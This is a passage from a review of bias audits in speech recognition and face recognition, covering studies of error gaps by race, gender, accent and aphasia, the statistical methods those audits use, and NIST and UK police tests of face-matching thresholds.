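Comparing identical phrases also doesn't rule out a difference in the recordings. Two people can say the same words and get different transcripts because one had a worse microphone. In the 2020 study, the recordings of Black speakers all came from one collection and those of white speakers from another, so race and recording method were not independent. Koenecke and colleagues mentioned the Princeville tapes in their paper, but they had kept only interviews with generally good sound and thought the equipment was unlikely to have affected their main results.

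Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) examined this possibility in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. They ran Whisper, OpenAI's publicly available speech recognition model, on a larger version of the same collection of interviews with Black speakers. Its word error rate on separate utterances was 56% for Princeville and between 25% and 27% for two sites in Georgia, where linguists had made digital recordings.

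The researchers then found a documentary about Princeville, *This Side of the River*, that a professional crew had made with good digital equipment. Whisper's error rate on 316 utterances by Black residents in the film was 29%, about half the rate on the Princeville interviews and close to the Georgia figures. Li and colleagues concluded that recording quality was a confounder, because it affects the error rate and also varies between places where people speak differently.

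The film is useful evidence, but it differs from the interviews in more than sound. Film-makers choose people who speak well on camera and cut the parts that are hard to follow. The residents may also have spoken more formally to a film crew, and Li and colleagues call for research on speaking style. Whisper's training data came from the internet and the film is on YouTube, so Whisper might have been trained on it.

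Other results in the same paper suggest that tape is only part of the explanation. Princeville's language was also unusual. The researchers trained small language models on the transcripts from each site, and most of these models predicted the Princeville transcripts much less well than those from other places. In a test on whole interviews, Whisper's error rate was 33% for Princeville but 22%, the average for the collection, for interviews taped in Washington in the late 1960s. When utterances were tested separately, though, error rates for the Washington tapes were also considerably higher than for most of the digital recordings.

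Tape cannot explain the whole gap in the 2020 study either, since only the 21 speakers from Princeville were on tape. The Washington interviews were digital, but their median error rate was still 0.31, compared with 0.15 and 0.18 in California. Without Princeville, three-quarters of the remaining Black speakers would be from Washington, so the gap would probably shrink but not disappear. Repeating the analysis without Princeville would show whether this is right, and Koenecke and colleagues have published their data. Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so their study cannot show how large a racial gap would remain with equally good recordings.

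In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tried to answer that question with a different dataset, Fair-Speech, in which 593 people of several ethnic groups read out requests to a voice assistant. They tested versions of Whisper in 34 combinations of model and settings, estimated the background noise in each recording and adjusted for it statistically. Error rates still differed between ethnic groups in all 34 cases. The adjustment widened the relative gap between the best-served and worst-served groups by 15% on average. But a noise estimate does not capture echo or distortion, so the researchers could not rule out that the recordings still had some effect.

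Whether evaluators should remove differences in recording quality depends on what caused those differences. A linguist's choice of a cassette recorder in 2004 doesn't affect how well a phone understands its owner today, so a fair test should remove its effect. But some differences also exist in everyday life. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) recommends equal recording quality for every group in a test, but also sees value in including noisy recordings, because real users, especially poorer ones, often have old equipment and noisy surroundings. A test that uses only studio recordings can miss the faults that affect these users most. There is little evidence on how common such faults are. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on bias in speech software, found that systematic audits across different devices were "largely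 absent".

### A comparison within one region

Comparing people from the same region, in the same collection of recordings, avoids several of these problems. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on speakers from Washington State. They all read words from a list, each placed in the same short sentence, so differences in region, topic and grammar could not explain a gap in accuracy between groups.

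The average word error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. It was 23% for Mexican American speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. Apple's and Google's systems each had a gap of 10 percentage points between African American and white speakers. Amazon's had a gap of 2 points, with error rates of 9% and 7%, and IBM's had none, with 21% for both groups.

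Scott and colleagues describe the recordings as consistently good and made under constant conditions, but they do not name the microphones or describe the rooms, so readers cannot check how equal the conditions were. Using these recordings is still better than comparing two separate collections.

A bigger problem is that the study had only four people in each group. If one African American speaker had an error rate 20 points above what is typical for the group, the group's average would rise by 5 points, which is the size of the whole gap. The paper's tables are also inconsistent, with one listing four African American speakers and another listing three. The study tested the versions of the systems available in 2022.

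The researchers attribute the gap largely to vowels, such as those in "cot" and "caught", which some speakers pronounce the same and others pronounce differently. Their counts give this explanation little support, because only 13 of the 1,854 errors Apple's software made on the African American speakers' words occurred together with any of the three pronunciation features in the paper's table of errors. The study is better evidence that a gap can exist among people from one region who read the same words than it is about which sounds cause the gap.

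### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

Speech software has improved a great deal since 2020. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gaps between accents had shrunk as well. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British English, with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

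The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American English and the English of Vietnamese speakers. The gap fell significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the set with Irish English, it grew again with each of the last few releases. In the other, the system that did best on the Vietnamese accent still had a gap of 10 points.

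New systems sometimes performed much worse than older ones, mostly for speakers with minority accents. In the worst case, the error rate for one accent rose by 65 percentage points from one release to the next. Metzger and colleagues attribute this to how companies test their software. Developers always check mainstream American English before a release, so they notice if recognition gets worse for it, but they often don't check other accents.

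The study's evidence that gaps are not closing is weaker than it may seem. With only 16 systems, a modest improvement might not reach statistical significance. The systems also had different purposes. The 65-point rise came from Meta's MMS, which was meant to cover more than a thousand languages, and someone who wanted good English transcripts could have chosen an older program. Comparing the best system available each year would better reflect what users experience. Most speakers in the study had learned English as a second language. The study did not include African American English, so it cannot show whether the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found has closed.

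Mojarad and Tang's results bear on African American English. In two of the families of systems they tested, they compared a smaller model with a larger one, or a model trained on less data with one trained on more. The larger model, or the one trained on more data, made fewer errors overall, but a missing "is" or "are" raised its error rate at least as much as it raised the other model's.

A system can also become less fair after developers have tested it. Companies often compress a model to run it on a phone or cut its costs. Ginjala and colleagues used a method called pruning to remove half of the numerical weights in the largest version of Whisper. The error rate on Fair-Speech rose by 7.9 percentage points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers, who had the lowest error rate. It hardly changed for white speakers. The gap between Black and Asian speakers more than doubled.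 If each error takes five seconds to correct, Black speakers' extra correction time rose from 30 to 64 seconds for every minute of speech.

Other ways of compressing a model had different effects. Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one narrowed the gaps between groups in 21 of 27 comparisons but made the transcripts less accurate overall. Auditors who test only the full model therefore learn little about the fairness of the compressed version on people's phones.

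### When another program relies on the transcript

Other software often uses transcripts as input, so transcription errors can affect people who never see the text. In *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied such a case at a non-profit organisation in the United States that tutors small groups of school students in mathematics online. Whisper transcribes the sessions, and a second program checks the transcripts for six techniques that help students learn, such as asking them to explain their reasoning. Coaches use the results to help the tutors improve.

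The researchers first repeated the 2020 study's method with 18 Black and 16 white tutors. They matched the tutors' utterances by length, the speaker's approximate age and preferred pronouns, and, unlike Koenecke and colleagues, background noise. Whisper's word error rate was 0.48 for Black tutors and 0.39 for white tutors.

They then compared 3,042 pairs of identical phrases with similar noise levels. Whisper uses the surrounding words to work out what someone said, so they cut each phrase out of its recording and had Whisper transcribe it alone. The error rate was 0.58 for Black tutors and 0.52 for white tutors, a smaller gap than on the full utterances. This is better evidence than the original phrase test that noise alone does not explain the gap. The tutors all used the same tutoring platform, but they worked remotely, and their microphones may have differed in ways that the noise measurement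 would not detect.

To find out how the errors affected the feedback, the researchers had experts mark the six techniques by hand in human-made transcripts of 13 Black and 13 white tutors. They then ran the second program on those transcripts and on Whisper's.

| Share of utterances with a teaching technique | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reading human transcripts | 27.1% | 23.3% |
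| Program using human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Program using Whisper's transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

According to the experts, the Black tutors used the techniques more often. With so few tutors, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.091; researchers usually require a value below 0.05). The program found a similar difference when it used human transcripts, and this difference was statistically significant. When it used Whisper's transcripts, it found almost no difference between the two groups. Whisper's errors caused the program to miss techniques used by both groups, but it missed more of those used by the Black tutors.

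Nothing in the final scores pointed to a problem, which became visible only because experts had independently judged what the tutors did.

Ezema and colleagues reduced the problem by training Whisper further on equal amounts of speech from Black and white tutors. In this part of the data, its error rate fell from 0.44 to 0.35 for Black tutors and from 0.32 to 0.28 for white tutors. The second program also became better at recognising the Black tutors' techniques, while its accuracy for white tutors stayed the same.

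Such training may help only with recordings similar to the training data. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on the interviews with Black speakers, its average error rate fell from 34% to 27% on other utterances from those interviews, but rose from 29% to 82% on the Princeville film.

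## Speech recognition for men and women: why studies disagree

Researchers have often compared how well speech recognition works for men and women, with contradictory results. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Felix Herron and colleagues, lists four studies that found significantly more errors for women, four that found significantly fewer, and three in which the result depended on the subgroup.

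Studies may disagree partly because they test different software. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a study of AI models that take spoken input, cites earlier work in which some systems worked less well for men and others less well for women. But Herron and colleagues note that most studies find different systems biased against the same groups. They suspect that much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' methods.

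### The gap in YouTube's captions

In *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, Tatman (2017) checked the captions on videos by 80 people, eight men and eight women from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. As part of an internet craze, they had all read out a list of words that reveal their accent, such as "caramel" and "pajamas". Single words are hard for software to recognize because they come without context.

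The word error rate was significantly higher for women than for men. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (Jimenez and Kern, 2026) gives the averages as 51% for women and 37% for men. The gap was largest among New Zealanders, at 60% for women and 27% for men. Among Scots, the rate was slightly higher for men.

Tatman had only one recording of each person, made on that person's own equipment. The statistical analysis allowed for random differences between individuals, including in sound quality, but it could not remove a systematic difference, such as women's recordings being noisier on the whole. To test whether higher voices were the cause, Tatman also made seven versions of one woman's recording by raising and lowering its pitch. YouTube made only 9 errors in 434 words, too few to reveal an effect of pitch.

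*Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) then tested YouTube's captions again, along with Microsoft's Bing Speech, on four dialects of American English. Neither system's error rates differed reliably between men and women, although YouTube's did differ by dialect and race. (Herron and colleagues list this study, apparently by mistake, among those that found worse results for women.) Leaving out speakers from New Zealand and Scotland does not explain the change, because the gender gap in the first study averaged 13 percentage points in the three American regions alone.

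Tatman suggested an untested explanation on The Vocal Fries, a podcast about language and discrimination. Women tend to speak a little more quietly than men, so when both speak with the same effort in the same room, the women's recordings contain more noise relative to speech. If this is right, loudness is a mediator (gender affects loudness, which affects accuracy), and the women in the first study really did get worse captions. The remedy would then be software that handles quiet or noisy speech better, because higher-pitched voices would not be the problem.

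Jimenez and Kern found almost no gender gap in YouTube's Spanish captions. Among 278 speakers from seven countries, the error rate was 20% for women and 21% for men. Loudness predicted errors better than gender, pitch or country did. However, the Mexican recordings came from talks at public events, while the others came from volunteers who recorded prepared sentences. Loudness may therefore partly reflect differences between the two sets of recordings.

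### Twice as many errors for men

In Meta's Fair-Speech dataset, which Ginjala and colleagues later used to test compressed models, the gap is reversed, with more errors for men than for women. For *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), Veliche, Huang and colleagues paid 321 women and 272 men in the United States to record voice commands in their own words. The large version of Whisper had an error rate of 3.9% for women and 7.9% for men. Three other systems made 1.5 to 2.6 times as many errors for men as for women.

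The paper relates this to a sociolinguistic theory that women tend to use more standard speech. But it also reports that far more of the Black speakers' recordings came from men than from women, while the reverse was true of Asian speakers. Whisper's error rate was 9.5% for Black speakers and between 3.7% and 5.1% for every other ethnic group. Ethnicity therefore confounded the comparison of men and women.

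A rough calculation shows how much of the gap between men and women could be due to ethnicity. If Whisper worked equally well for men and women of the same ethnicity, and every Black speaker in the dataset were a man, the error rate would be about 7.6% for men and 4.0% for women, close to the real figures. But some of the Black speakers were women, so ethnicity alone probably explains only part of the gap.

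Herron and colleagues reanalysed the dataset with three systems, including a medium-sized version of Whisper. When they compared men and women of the same ethnicity, age group, first language and socioeconomic background, the overall gender difference was no longer statistically significant. The systems made many more errors on women's speech than on men's in some of these matched groups, and many fewer in others.

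Two other odd results turned out to depend on the mix of speakers. People aged 31 to 45 had the highest error rate of any age group, which is suspicious because voices change little in middle age. This difference disappeared in the matched comparison. Native English speakers also seemed to have higher error rates than some non-native speakers, but among native speakers only Black people had unusually high rates. Black speakers still had higher error rates whatever their other traits.

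Herron and colleagues conclude that gender has no broad effect on performance. That is plausible for the systems they tested, but the matched groups were small, so the analysis could have missed a modest difference. They also excluded speakers with extreme error rates, some above 100%. Such a rate may come from a faulty recording or from a speaker the software cannot understand at all, whom an audit should find. Reporting results with and without these speakers would show whether the exclusion matters.

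### Counting people, not recordings

A speech test can contain thousands of recordings from only a few dozen people. Suppose one member of a group supplies 70 recordings with an error rate of 40%, and three others supply 10 each with an error rate of 10%. The average over all recordings is 31%, which mostly reflects one person's recordings. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging each speaker's recordings first and then averaging the speakers, which gives 17.5%.

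Treating every recording as independent also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because recordings of the same person tend to have similar error rates. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, propose a method called mixed-effects Poisson regression to deal with this:

log(λ) = log(N) + μ + r + θx

- λ is the expected number of errors in one recording, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Including N allows for the fact that longer recordings contain more errors.
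- μ is the effect of the speaker's group, such as men or women.
- r is the speaker's personal effect, which is the same in all of that person's recordings. These effects follow a bell curve, as in the Bing audit's multilevel model.
- x stands for other factors, such as age or background noise, and θ for how strongly each affects the errors.

The Poisson distribution is a standard way to describe counts of events, in this case errors. "Mixed-effects" means that the model combines fixed effects, such as the effect of group, with random effects for individual speakers. Because the equation uses logarithms, a difference in μ corresponds to a ratio of error rates. If μ is 0.33 higher for men than for women, men's expected error rate is about 1.39 times as high (e^0.33).

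Veliche and colleagues estimated this ratio for one of Meta's systems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.26 to 1.53. But the model they describe includes only gender and the individual speaker. Without ethnicity as a factor, even this method cannot separate the effect of being a man from the effect of the dataset's unequal ethnic mix.

Liu and colleagues tested their regression method on simulated data in which two groups had the same true error rate. With 100 speakers per group and large differences between individuals, simply comparing error rates wrongly showed a significant gap in 43% of the simulations. The regression did so in 5%, the share expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.

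They then compared men and women using one system and two test sets of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, with 40 and 33 speakers. With the simple method, men's error rate was 14% lower than women's in the first set and 34% higher in the second, and both differences were statistically significant. In the regression, neither difference was significant. Two research teams using the simple method on the same software could therefore have published opposite conclusions, so chance probably explains some of the contradictions in the literature.

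Adjusting for the words in each recording brought both ratios closer to 1. This is reasonable for audiobooks, because the readers did not choose the words. But when people speak freely, their wording may be one of the ways gender affects recognition accuracy, in which case the adjustment would remove part of the difference being measured.

### How many speakers an audit needs

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that an evaluator needs in each of two groups:

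n > 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the evaluator wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of speakers' error rates, a measure of how much they vary within a group. The z values depend on how much risk of a wrong answer the evaluator accepts. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If σ is 0.15 and the gap is 0.1, or 10 percentage points, then n is 2 × 2.8² × 0.15² / 0.1², or about 35. (The paper describes a test that looks for a gap in one direction only, which would need about 28, but its answer of 35 matches the usual test for a gap in either direction.)

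Detecting smaller gaps takes many more speakers. With the same variation between speakers, a gap of 5 points would take about 140 people per group, and a gap of 1 point, like the one in YouTube's Spanish captions, about 3,500. More recordings of the same people help only a little, because they make the estimate of each person's error rate more precise but do not reduce the real differences between people.

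Some studies also compare groups of very unequal size. *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (2023) examined thousands of Indian lecture videos and found lower median error rates for women, by 0.9 percentage points on YouTube and 2.3 with Whisper. More than 95% of the speakers were men, so a few women who lecture unusually clearly could have produced the difference.

Dividing speakers into finer groups makes the shortage worse. Fair-Speech classifies its 593 speakers by gender (two groups), age (four), ethnicity (seven), income (three) and whether English is their first language. That makes 336 combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average. Having 35 people in every combination would require almost 12,000 speakers.

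Evaluators can get larger samples by merging groups that are unlikely to differ, such as people in their thirties and forties. Merging several small ethnic groups into "other" also gives a larger sample, but it may conceal a problem that affects only one of them. An evaluator who looks for the worst-served combination of characteristics by picking the highest error rate from many tiny groups will often pick a group with a few unusual speakers. Herron and colleagues found that Whisper did worst on a subgroup of Native Hawaiians, although it made far fewer errors on Native Hawaiians as a whole than on Black speakers. They warn that such fine-grained results are more likely to be wrong.

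### An audit with people who have aphasia

An evaluator who has enough speakers and a suitable statistical model still has other choices to make. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) show how three of these choices affect an audit in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. They studied people with aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain injury, who may depend on speech software because the condition often makes typing difficult as well.

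The team ran recorded interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 people without it through services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI. They collected the transcripts in October 2023, so the companies' current products may perform differently. In a standard audit, error rates were 6 to 10 percentage points higher for the speakers with aphasia on every service.

One pitfall is how evaluators clean up the text before they count errors. If a speaker says "H- h- he he wanted to", the evaluator has to decide whether a transcript that reads "He wanted to" is correct. All six people with aphasia whom the team asked preferred the version without fillers, word fragments or repetitions. The choice of cleaning method changed the average error rate for speakers with aphasia by no more than 2 points, and results were similar for the other speakers, so it had little effect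 on the gap between the two groups. But it did change which service looked better. Whisper significantly outperformed Amazon's service with minimal cleaning but did worse than Amazon's with the most thorough cleaning.

Treating everyone with aphasia as one group had a much larger effect. People with fluent aphasia can produce whole sentences but use wrong words or sounds, while people with non-fluent aphasia struggle to get words out. The average error rate was 7% for speakers without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, so the gap was 6 points for one kind and 14 for the other. For global aphasia, the most severe form, the error rate was 31%, though only 12 people in the sample had it.

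Mei and colleagues also used regression to adjust for age, education, background noise and other factors, and estimated that aphasia raised the error rate by 6.6 points. But they also adjusted for the share of each recording that was silent. Long pauses are often a symptom of aphasia and one way it raises the error rate, so this adjustment probably made the estimate too low. In the same regression, women's estimated error rate was 2.5 points below men's, and the gender gap was wider among people with more severe aphasia.

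The remaining pitfall is relying on word error rate alone, which does not distinguish misheard words from invented ones. In an earlier study cited by Mei and colleagues, a speaker described a viral illness and Whisper added that the person had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Mei and colleagues checked a subset of Whisper's transcripts by hand and confirmed that 56 contained invented passages. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 70% of the study's recordings but 53 of those 56 transcripts. Their word error rate was roughly twice that of the other speakers, but their rate of confirmed inventions was seven times as high, at 1.2% of recordings compared with 0.2%.

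## Face recognition: skin tone, hair, lighting and match thresholds

Software can do three jobs with a picture of a face. Detection means finding where the face is. Classification means putting it in a category, such as male or female. The third job, matching, is the only one that is strictly speaking face recognition. It means judging whether two pictures show the same person, as a phone does before it unlocks.

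The best-known findings of racial bias in "face recognition" come from tests of gender classification. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object that critics widely cite two such tests against matching software, which neither test examined. A classifier assigns one picture to a category fixed during its training. A matching program turns each face into a list of numbers and compares two lists, usually for people who were not in its training data.

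*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found no simple link between the two kinds of error. Pictures that a classifier had assigned to the wrong gender were less likely than others to be falsely matched to someone else. But when a classifier got a person's gender right in some pictures and wrong in others, face recognition software was more likely to miss that those pictures showed the same person.

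Software has to detect a face before it can do either of the other jobs. Exam software that can't find a student's face, for example, can't check who the student is. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) measured detection errors on pictures that had been deliberately degraded, for example with noise or blur. The average error was 8.5% for people with lighter skin and 9.7% for people with darker skin. The gap was widest among masculine-presenting younger adults, with 27 errors on darker-skinned people for every 20 on lighter-skinned people. Because the pictures were degraded, these figures don't show how often detection fails on a good photograph.

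### Gender Shades and the companies' response

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited gender classification services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing photo collections showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They sorted the politicians by gender and by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types, and counted the first three types as lighter.

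In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a second audit, *Actionable Auditing*, which used the same photographs. The last column of the table comes from that audit.

| Service | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
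| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

An audit by gender alone or by skin type alone would have found a smaller gap. Face++ made almost no errors on darker-skinned men, but that doesn't prove it was good at judging their faces. A classifier that tends to label darker-skinned faces "male" will be right about nearly all the men and wrong about many of the women.

The audit did not establish why the errors occurred. Most of the lighter-skinned politicians came from the Nordic countries and the darker-skinned ones from Africa, so skin type varied with face shape, hairstyle and each parliament's portrait style. Buolamwini and Gebru partly addressed this by looking at the South African politicians separately. Darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates, so differences between countries' photographs cannot be the whole explanation.

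The second audit took place in August 2018, about six months after the first results appeared. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at the three companies named in the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies it had not named, Amazon and the smaller American company Kairos, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that public naming pushed the first three companies to act, but the evidence is weak because it covers only five companies and there is no record of what each was already planning. The results are much better evidence that the faces were not inherently too hard to classify, since most of the gap was removed in little over a year.

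The problem persisted elsewhere in the field. The 2021 study of matching and gender errors included a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves. Its gap between groups on the parliamentarians' portraits was similar to the gap the commercial services had shown in the first audit.

### Skin colour, hair or the shape of the face

*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar and colleagues, 2018), by a team mostly from IBM, tested whether dark skin itself caused the classifiers' errors. The researchers changed the skin colour in photographs and left the rest of the face as it was. The classifiers' answers mostly stayed the same, so the researchers concluded that skin type was not driving the errors. The accuracy gap also remained when they cropped out the hair. They then analysed which parts of the image influenced the classifiers, and found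 differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks. Lip and eye makeup also strongly biased the classifiers towards answering "female".

This experiment separates skin colour from the features that tend to accompany it, which was not possible with the parliamentarians' portraits. But recolouring a finished photograph does not reproduce what happens when a camera takes a badly lit picture of a dark face. If the outline of the cheeks is lost in shadow, lightening the skin afterwards does not restore it. The result therefore applies only to skin colour in pictures that already show the face clearly.

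Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, tested two gender classifiers on artificial faces. A face generator produced grids of pictures in which one or two traits changed step by step, such as skin tone from left to right and hair length from top to bottom, while the rest of the face stayed as constant as possible. People then described each picture, and the researchers compared the classifiers' answers with these descriptions. In ordinary photographs, errors had varied with gender and skin colour. In the generated pictures, they varied with gender, hair length, age and facial hair, and skin colour had no clear effect.

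Muthukumar and colleagues showed that a gap persists when hair is not visible, and Balakrishnan and colleagues showed that hair length affects the algorithm's answer when hair is visible. Both findings can be true if hair adds to a gap that also has other causes.

Neither result means that the software worked well for darker-skinned women. If a classifier associates short hair with men, and Black women in a country's parliament more often wear their hair short, it works less well for them. Hair is then a mediator, like the hairstyles in the example from Barocas and colleagues.

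Generated faces also have limits of their own:

- The generator learned from real photographs, in which traits go together. A request for darker skin may subtly change the nose or hair as well, and human checkers can correct only for changes they notice.
- A generated person has no gender to be right about. The answer key records what observers thought, so if they also take short-haired women for men, the classifier's mistake will count as correct.
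- The generator doesn't photograph anybody, so the test leaves out exposure, lighting and the height of the camera.

Artificial faces pose a further problem for testing matching software, because they belong to nobody and two pictures of the same artificial face have no true identity in common. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) dealt with this by asking people whether the faces in 48,000 pairs looked like the same person. The researchers collected 555,000 human judgments and used them to test three publicly available matching models. These judgments are a workable answer key for easy pairs but a doubtful one for hard pairs. Matching programs are often more accurate than people, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes, so the software may be right when it disagrees with the observers.

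### What the camera contributes

*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, a 2019 study by Cynthia Cook and colleagues, examined the role of cameras. It used data from a US government trial in which 363 volunteers tried eleven commercial systems for photographing people at a checkpoint. The researchers estimated how much light each volunteer's skin reflected and used one matching program to compare every system's pictures with earlier pictures of the same people.

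People with darker skin took longer to get through, and their two pictures got lower similarity scores, which makes a false non-match more likely. Skin reflectance predicted these differences better than self-reported race. But the effect on the scores varied by system and was close to zero for the most accurate one. Since the matching program was always the same, this variation must have come from how the systems took the pictures.

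Skin tone can therefore affect face recognition, at least for matching, through the way a camera records it. This is consistent with the recolouring experiment, which involved a different task and used existing photographs.

NIST's much larger tests support the same conclusion. Grother and colleagues found that, with American mugshots, false non-matches were least common for white and African American people. With pictures taken at border crossings, they were generally most common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Police take mugshots with a standard set-up designed to give good pictures of everyone, whereas border officials have little time and poor control over lighting. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's regularly updated page of test results, notes that underexposure hides detail in dark skin (and overexposure does the same in fair skin), and that a camera at a fixed height photographs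 very tall or short people at an angle.

Better photography can therefore remove many false non-matches. It does less for false matches, which can occur between two excellent pictures.

### How one threshold can produce unequal errors

A matching program gives every pair of pictures a similarity score. The owner of the system chooses a threshold, and the program reports a match if the score reaches it. A higher threshold prevents some false matches but causes more false non-matches, because two pictures of the same person taken years apart may score below it.

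Suppose a face recognition system gives two different people from group A an average similarity score of 0.3, and two different people from group B an average of 0.4. In each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the owner sets the match threshold at 0.6, it is three standard deviations above group A's average, which gives a false match rate of about 0.13%. The same threshold is only two standard deviations above group B's average, so group B's false match rate is about 2.3%, roughly 17 times as high.

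The owner could make the false match rates equal by raising the threshold for group B to 0.7. But suppose that two pictures of the same person in group B score 0.8 on average, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. The false non-match rate for group B would rise from 2.3% to 16%, so many more people in that group would be locked out.

Almost all deployed systems use one threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies for instead setting thresholds by group to equalise false match rates, then comparing false non-match rates. This hides any difference in false matches and misstates the false non-match rates people would experience. An evaluator has to use the system's actual threshold and report both error rates for each group.

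A program trained on too few people from one group doesn't learn to tell their faces apart well. As a result, it can give match scores that are too high when it compares photos of two different people from that group.

### NIST's results, then and now

For the 2019 report, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the police records stated race, so for the rest the team used country of birth as a proxy and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

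False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than for men, and for children and old people than for the middle-aged.

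In the report, several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, as one would expect if results depend on whose faces a developer trains on. A few highly accurate programs for searching databases had no detectable difference in false matches between groups, which makes it hard to argue that some populations look too much alike for software to distinguish.

The current figures come from the table on NIST's page, last updated on 5 March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then calculates the rate for 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes), comparing people only with others in the same group. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, the Federation of American Scientists found that in the top-performing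 system of March 2025, the false match rate for women over 65 from West Africa was still 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

That ratio compares the worst of 50 groups with one of the best, so it is far larger than the ratio between most pairs of groups. NIST also publishes steadier measures, such as the ratio between East Africans and Eastern Europeans averaged over age and sex. The underlying rates are also small. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, an older summary of NIST's results, says that ratios above 100 often correspond to absolute differences below one percentage point.

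For somebody unlocking a phone, such a small difference rarely matters. It can matter a great deal in a search, where the program compares one picture with everyone in a database. If the program treats each comparison separately, the chance of at least one false match is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is the false match rate for a single pair, N is the number of people in the database, and P is the chance that a search produces at least one false match. With p at 3 in 100,000 and 10,000 people from the same group in the database, P is 26%. For a group whose false match rate is ten times as high, P is 95%. A gap of 0.027 percentage points in single comparisons therefore becomes a gap of 69 points in a search. NIST warns that the formula does not apply to some search programs, which do more than compare pairs one by one, so evaluators have to test searches directly.

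### A test of the UK police database

The UK published such a test in December 2025. British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from, say, a security camera or a doorbell. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), using software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the government's measurement institute, tested that software on 401 volunteers for its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets.

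The laboratory searched for the volunteers among roughly 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer's own picture was in the database for 3,513 searches and missing for another 3,914, so any match the program returned in the second group was false.

With no threshold, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, which leaves almost no room for a gap between groups. The gaps appeared in the searches for people who were not there:

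| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

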